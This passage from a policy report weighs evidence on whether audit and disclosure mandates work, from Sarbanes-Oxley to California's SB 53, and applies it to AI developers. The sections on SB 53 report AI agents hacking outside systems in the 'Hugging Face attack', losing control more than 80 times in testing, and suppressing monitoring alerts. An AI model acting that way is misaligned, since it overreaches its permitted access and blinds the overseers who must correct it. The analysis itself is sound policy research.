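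The Gujarat experiment met both conditions, which few other studies come close to doing. It assigned plants to the new system at random, and engineers repeated readings regardless of what the auditor had reported.

### Auditors' opinions on financial controls

The largest body of evidence concerns Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. US companies could delay complying if their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, so if they behave differently once the larger one has to comply, the rule is a likely reason.

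*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Companies that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, as Congress had intended, but they also faced costs, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small firms. But share value measures only shareholders' gains and losses. Someone harmed by a dangerous AI model may own no shares in its developer, so a similar fall at an AI company would be weak evidence of whether an audit law was worthwhile.

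Iliev's comparison of small US companies also can't isolate the auditor's contribution, because companies below the size threshold could put off both the managers' own assessment and the auditor's opinion on it. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied 2007 to 2014, when managers of small companies had to assess their controls but no auditor had to check the assessment. They estimated the savings from the exemption by comparing how audit fees grew at exempt and non-exempt companies, as the law blog Freewritings (2018) explains.

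Exempt companies saved $388 million in fees. Ge and colleagues compared this saving with two costs of weak controls that managers had failed to disclose. Operating performance was $719 million lower because the companies didn't fix the controls, and $935 million in market losses came late because investors didn't know the controls were weak.

The two costs add up to more than four times the savings, but that total overstates the loss, because a delayed fall in share price mostly moves money from people who bought before the fall to people who sold before it. The $719 million is a better figure to compare with the fees saved, and is still nearly twice as large. It depends on an estimate of which exempt companies had hidden weaknesses, since no auditor had checked. Even so, this is probably the most useful result in the financial literature for someone drafting an AI law, because it suggests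 that some managers who vouch for their own controls miss or hide faults, which then go unrepaired.

*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* found more value in the managers' assessment alone. It compared companies worth less than $150 million. Once managers at the smallest companies had to report on controls, the likelihood of material misstatements fell more at those companies than at slightly larger ones, which already needed an auditor's opinion as well. The larger companies had been subject to the full rule for about three years by then and may already have fixed the easy problems. Still, the result is a reason to require executives at smaller AI developers to assess and certify their controls, even where an outside audit would cost too much.

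A size threshold also changes how companies near it behave. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (Dharmapala, 2016) uses bunching to estimate what compliance costs: if the duty is expensive, unusually many companies will keep their public float just under $75 million. Some firms seem to have limited their size by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. They also announced more bad news, which lowers a share price, so their greater openness may have been a way to escape regulation. A frontier developer could similarly stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations. With only a few such models a year, there would be too few to show a statistical pattern, so officials would have to ask about each one.

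The threshold exists because the costs fall hardest on small companies. Compliance has a large fixed cost, according to *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016), so the Securities and Exchange Commission delayed the rule for small companies several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from needing the auditor's opinion. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, confirmed that small companies pay proportionately more, but cautioned that this doesn't prove the costs exceed the benefits.

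Requiring all companies, including exempt ones, to disclose whether an auditor has checked their controls would cost little. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the Commission consider such a requirement. An AI law could extend it to developers below the audit threshold, so that customers would at least know when no outsider had checked a developer's controls.

These findings are a better guide to the direction of the effect on AI developers than to its size. Researchers could compare thousands of listed companies and use measures of manipulated profits that don't depend on what managers admit. Half a dozen frontier developers are too few to compare those just above a threshold with those just below it, and there is not yet a similar way to measure how often developers hide safety tests.

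### What voluntary schemes achieved

The US chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness with local communities. In the early years, the association did not require outside audits and did little to members that fell short.

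*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used emissions data that plants had to report to the federal government whether or not their owners were members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

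King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can join for the reputation and change little. However, members differed from other companies before the scheme started, so they might have done even worse without it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for those differences in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and found that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants.

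The same two researchers found that Responsible Care reduced industrial accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Voluntary schemes may therefore work best against dangers that hurt the company itself. Theft of model weights is one such danger, because the developer loses its most valuable asset. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on other people, so a voluntary promise gives weaker protection.

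Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when promises to self-regulate lead to better conduct. They studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had reported their own violations under the Environmental Protection Agency's leniency policy and committed to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. The same was true of plants that had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

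These results are correlations, because plants chose whether to commit. They still give some reason to doubt that the White House Accord will work. The companies signed it while OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry, and no federal agency monitors whether they keep it. Steady monitoring with few dramatic threats seems to have worked better at the plants, and for AI developers that would mean regular inspections or audits.

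Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments using what the companies themselves published. King and Lenox might have judged Responsible Care more favorably if they had relied on its members' promotional material.

### Three mandates that disappointed

#### New York City's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13.

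The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no report might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and an employer whose audit went badly has a motive to decide that the law didn't require one.

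Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received two complaints about such tools in about two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so few complain.

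Frontier AI laws partly avoid this problem because training computation and revenue are easier to establish than how much a recruiter relied on a score. The problem recurs with incidents, because the developer decides whether an event meets the definition and so has to be reported.

#### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, with the FTC's approval. PwC concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017 the company's privacy controls were working well enough to provide reasonable assurance.

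During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed the data of millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The assessments gave no warning of the leak, and in March 2018 the public learned how large it was from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that the privacy assessments required by FTC orders were not really audits, because assessors could rely heavily on what management told them. An assessor can test the controls on a company's list and find them all in order even if the company has no effective control over what outside developers do with users' data.

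The FTC's second order, in 2019, came with a $5 billion penalty. It required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests itself, and barred it from relying mainly on management's statements. The chief executive must also certify compliance and can face personal penalties for a knowingly false certification. Illinois requires neither independent tests nor such a certification, so an audit there could fail in the same way as PwC's assessment, even if the auditor is honest and competent.

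#### Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft makers' employees carry out some of its certification work, because it lacks the staff to do it all. Engineers paid by Boeing checked on the government's behalf whether parts of the company's 737 MAX met federal standards. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

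In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees doing this work, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 investigation. Federal prosecutors also charged Boeing with fraud because two of its pilots had deceived the agency about an expansion of what MCAS could do. In 2021, the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families.

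Delegation differs from an external audit, and the crashes had technical causes that no reporting rule alone would have fixed. In AI, the closest match to an employee who does delegated work is the company's own release reviewer. A law might give the reviewer's signature official force, but the reviewer would still work for people who want to launch. In aviation, officials also became dependent on the company because it held most of the expertise. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the aviation regulator to approve the individuals who do delegated work and by penalising managers who interfere with them. An AI law could protect release reviewers in a similar way.

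Each of these mandates gave the company some control over its own oversight. Employers decided whether New York's law covered them, Facebook's managers supplied much of the assessor's evidence, and Boeing employed the people who checked its designs. The failures are good evidence against those arrangements, but they don't show that voluntary promises would have done better, because none of the three cases includes a comparison with similar companies that didn't have the duty.

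### The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is probably the nearest existing model for audits of AI developers. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They choose the auditor, but it cannot have sold them related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee cannot depend on the result. They must change auditors after ten consecutive years.

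Large accounting firms wrote most of the first reports, which came out in late 2024. The auditor gives a separate conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative for each duty. A platform that receives recommendations has one month to explain how it will carry them out, or why it won't. Illinois has no such deadline, and adding one would be easy.

Some of the auditors' conclusions were negative, which is modest evidence that auditors will publicly criticise the clients who pay them, at least when the law requires an answer on every duty. The broad duties were harder to audit. Platforms must reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to public debate, but there is no accepted test for these, and in some reports the auditors used definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platform. Auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on some matters that the European Commission was already investigating,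 which left gaps where readers most wanted an answer.

The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any platform had finished an audit. So far, the clearest sanction has come from the regulator's own work. The audits may still have led platforms to fix problems they would not otherwise have fixed. But because every large platform became subject to audits at about the same time, there is no similar unaudited group to compare them with, and the same will be true in Illinois.

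### The first year of California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not an audit. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge it and predicted that audits could return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)). The law has now been in effect for almost a year, which is enough for only a rough before-and-after comparison.

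#### What developers disclosed

The large developers already published much of what the law requires. METR counted twelve company frameworks in December 2025, and most leading developers released a system card, a document describing tests and risks, with each major model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that a developer whose cards already contained the required information would automatically comply with those duties. Full compliance could therefore leave the public with no more information than before. The benefit would come later, if a company under pressure wanted to stop publishing and the law prevented it from doing so.

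Most of the new information goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The state will start publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity, and until then nobody outside government can count the reports.

SB 53 doesn't stop developers from promising less. Less than eight weeks after it took effect, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause training. The law allows a developer to rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and gives reasons. The law may also encourage cautious wording, since a broken promise can now bring a fine. Anthropic gave other reasons for its decision, so the timing is not evidence that the law caused it. But scoring developers only on whether they keep their promises would miss cases where they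 weaken or remove them.

Critics expected SB 53 to achieve little by itself. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", and that sound regulation would also require verified compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but events in 2026 mostly fit its prediction.

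#### An alleged breach and an incident below the threshold

In February, the watchdog The Midas Project made the first public accusation, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and so perhaps the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that if the commitment's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and no penalty appears to have followed.

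The dispute was about what a sentence in a framework meant and whether a particular release complied with it. An auditor would have been useful because it could have asked how the company interpreted the sentence internally when it made the decision, while the public had only the two sides' statements.

SB 53's reporting duty then failed to cover the year's most serious known incident, the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even OpenAI considered the law too narrow. In August it asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

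#### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

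California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If this is true, an official with legal powers learned something that months of voluntary disclosure had not revealed.

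The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, so it should be treated with caution. A "loss of control" could mean anything from an agent visiting a forbidden website to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI may not have considered all 80 worth publishing. The legal powers also had limits. According to the complaint quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

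OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports. The claim of transparency is partly right. The fullest public account of any 2026 incident comes from OpenAI's report and METR's investigation, which no law required. Some of the state's evidence also comes from the company's disclosures, such as its October admission that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts.

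A developer that publishes its failures may give prosecutors the kind of evidence that a less open rival keeps private. If courts punish the open developer and nobody examines its rival, other developers will learn to disclose less. Regular audits of all large developers would reduce this effect, because keeping failures private would no longer protect a company from scrutiny.

#### What the first year can establish

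The Carnegie report by Ziosi and co-authors, published six days before the lawsuit, judges SB 53 by a different aim. It describes the law as partly a way to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. It calls the law a critical first step and says California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. It also leaves open several practical choices, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

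By that standard the first year was disappointing, at least judging by what became public. Most of what outsiders learned about dangerous behaviour came from victims, voluntary reports, journalists and a subpoena. Officials may have learned more from the confidential filings. Contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic and the state office that receives the filings, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. Their expertise is valuable, but such close ties are a reason for other researchers to assess the law too.

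The EU record is even shorter, because the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. It does not appear to have announced a fine against any of these developers.

Courts could also weaken disclosure laws before anyone can measure their effects. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires summaries of training data, arguing that compulsory disclosure violates its right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the appeals court tests the law. The disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois could all be at risk if the court applies "strict scrutiny", as SpaceXAI wants, but they would probably survive the "rational basis" test that California prefers.

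### Making the Illinois audits a fair test

Illinois could produce better evidence than SB 53 if it prepares before the audits begin. Developers could keep their logs from 2027, the last year without a compulsory audit. An independent team could later use the same method to search random samples of logs from 2027 and 2029, and calculate the share of incidents it found that the developer had disclosed in each year. This would avoid mistaking an increase in reports for an increase in danger, though it would not separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes.

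There are too few companies to compare with one another, but a randomized comparison is possible within them. Suppose six developers each have 20 similar controls, such as approvals for access to unreleased models, for a total of 120. An overseer picks 60 at random for intensive testing in the first year and leaves the other 60 to the ordinary audit. A year later, a separate team tests all 120. If it finds serious faults in 18 of the controls left to the ordinary audit and 6 of those tested intensively, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

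Faults within one company tend to have common causes, so the real uncertainty would be greater. A developer might also move staff from the other controls to the ones under intensive testing. The result would show what deeper audits add, but not whether an audit law is better than none. It would still be useful, because Illinois leaves the depth of the audit largely open.

### The cases compared

The last column below is a judgment about how closely each case resembles an audit of a frontier developer.

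| Case | Legal duty | Who chose the auditor | Sanction | Measured result | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, auditor's opinion on controls | Yearly, for companies above $75 million in public float | The company's audit committee | Regulator's penalties; prison for wilfully false certification | Exemption saved $388 million in fees, but unrepaired faults cost an estimated $719 million | Moderately: managers have similar motives, but AI has fewer companies and weaker standards |
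| Gujarat pollution audits | Audit for each plant in the scheme | Researchers, at random; under the old system, the plant | Regulator's penalties | About 80% fewer false reports | Well for tests that someone can repeat, poorly for judgments |
| Responsible Care | None | No compulsory audit in the years studied | Little or none | Slower progress on pollution; fewer accidents | Fairly well for promises without penalties |
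| Self-policing under the Clean Air Act | Pollution limits; the promise to self-police was voluntary | The plant checked itself | Ordinary fines, with leniency for self-reporting | Plants under close surveillance kept their promises more often | Fairly well, as a case for steady monitoring |
| New York City hiring law | Yearly bias audit | Employer | Up to $1,500 per violation | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit | Well for incident definitions, less for company thresholds |
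| Facebook privacy assessments | Assessment every two years | Facebook, with FTC approval | $5 billion penalty in 2019 | No warning of the Cambridge Analytica leak | Very well, as a warning about relying on management |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Federal certification, partly delegated | Boeing employed the people doing delegated checks | Settlement of more than $2.5 billion | Boeing pilots deceived the regulator; 346 people died in two crashes | Partly: closest to a developer's own reviewers |
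| Digital Services Act | Yearly audit for the largest platforms | Platform | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Some negative findings; no comparison group | Well in design, but effects are still unclear |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports, without an audit | No auditor | Up to $1 million per violation | No clear rise in public disclosure; no known fine | Directly, but for one year and without a comparison group |
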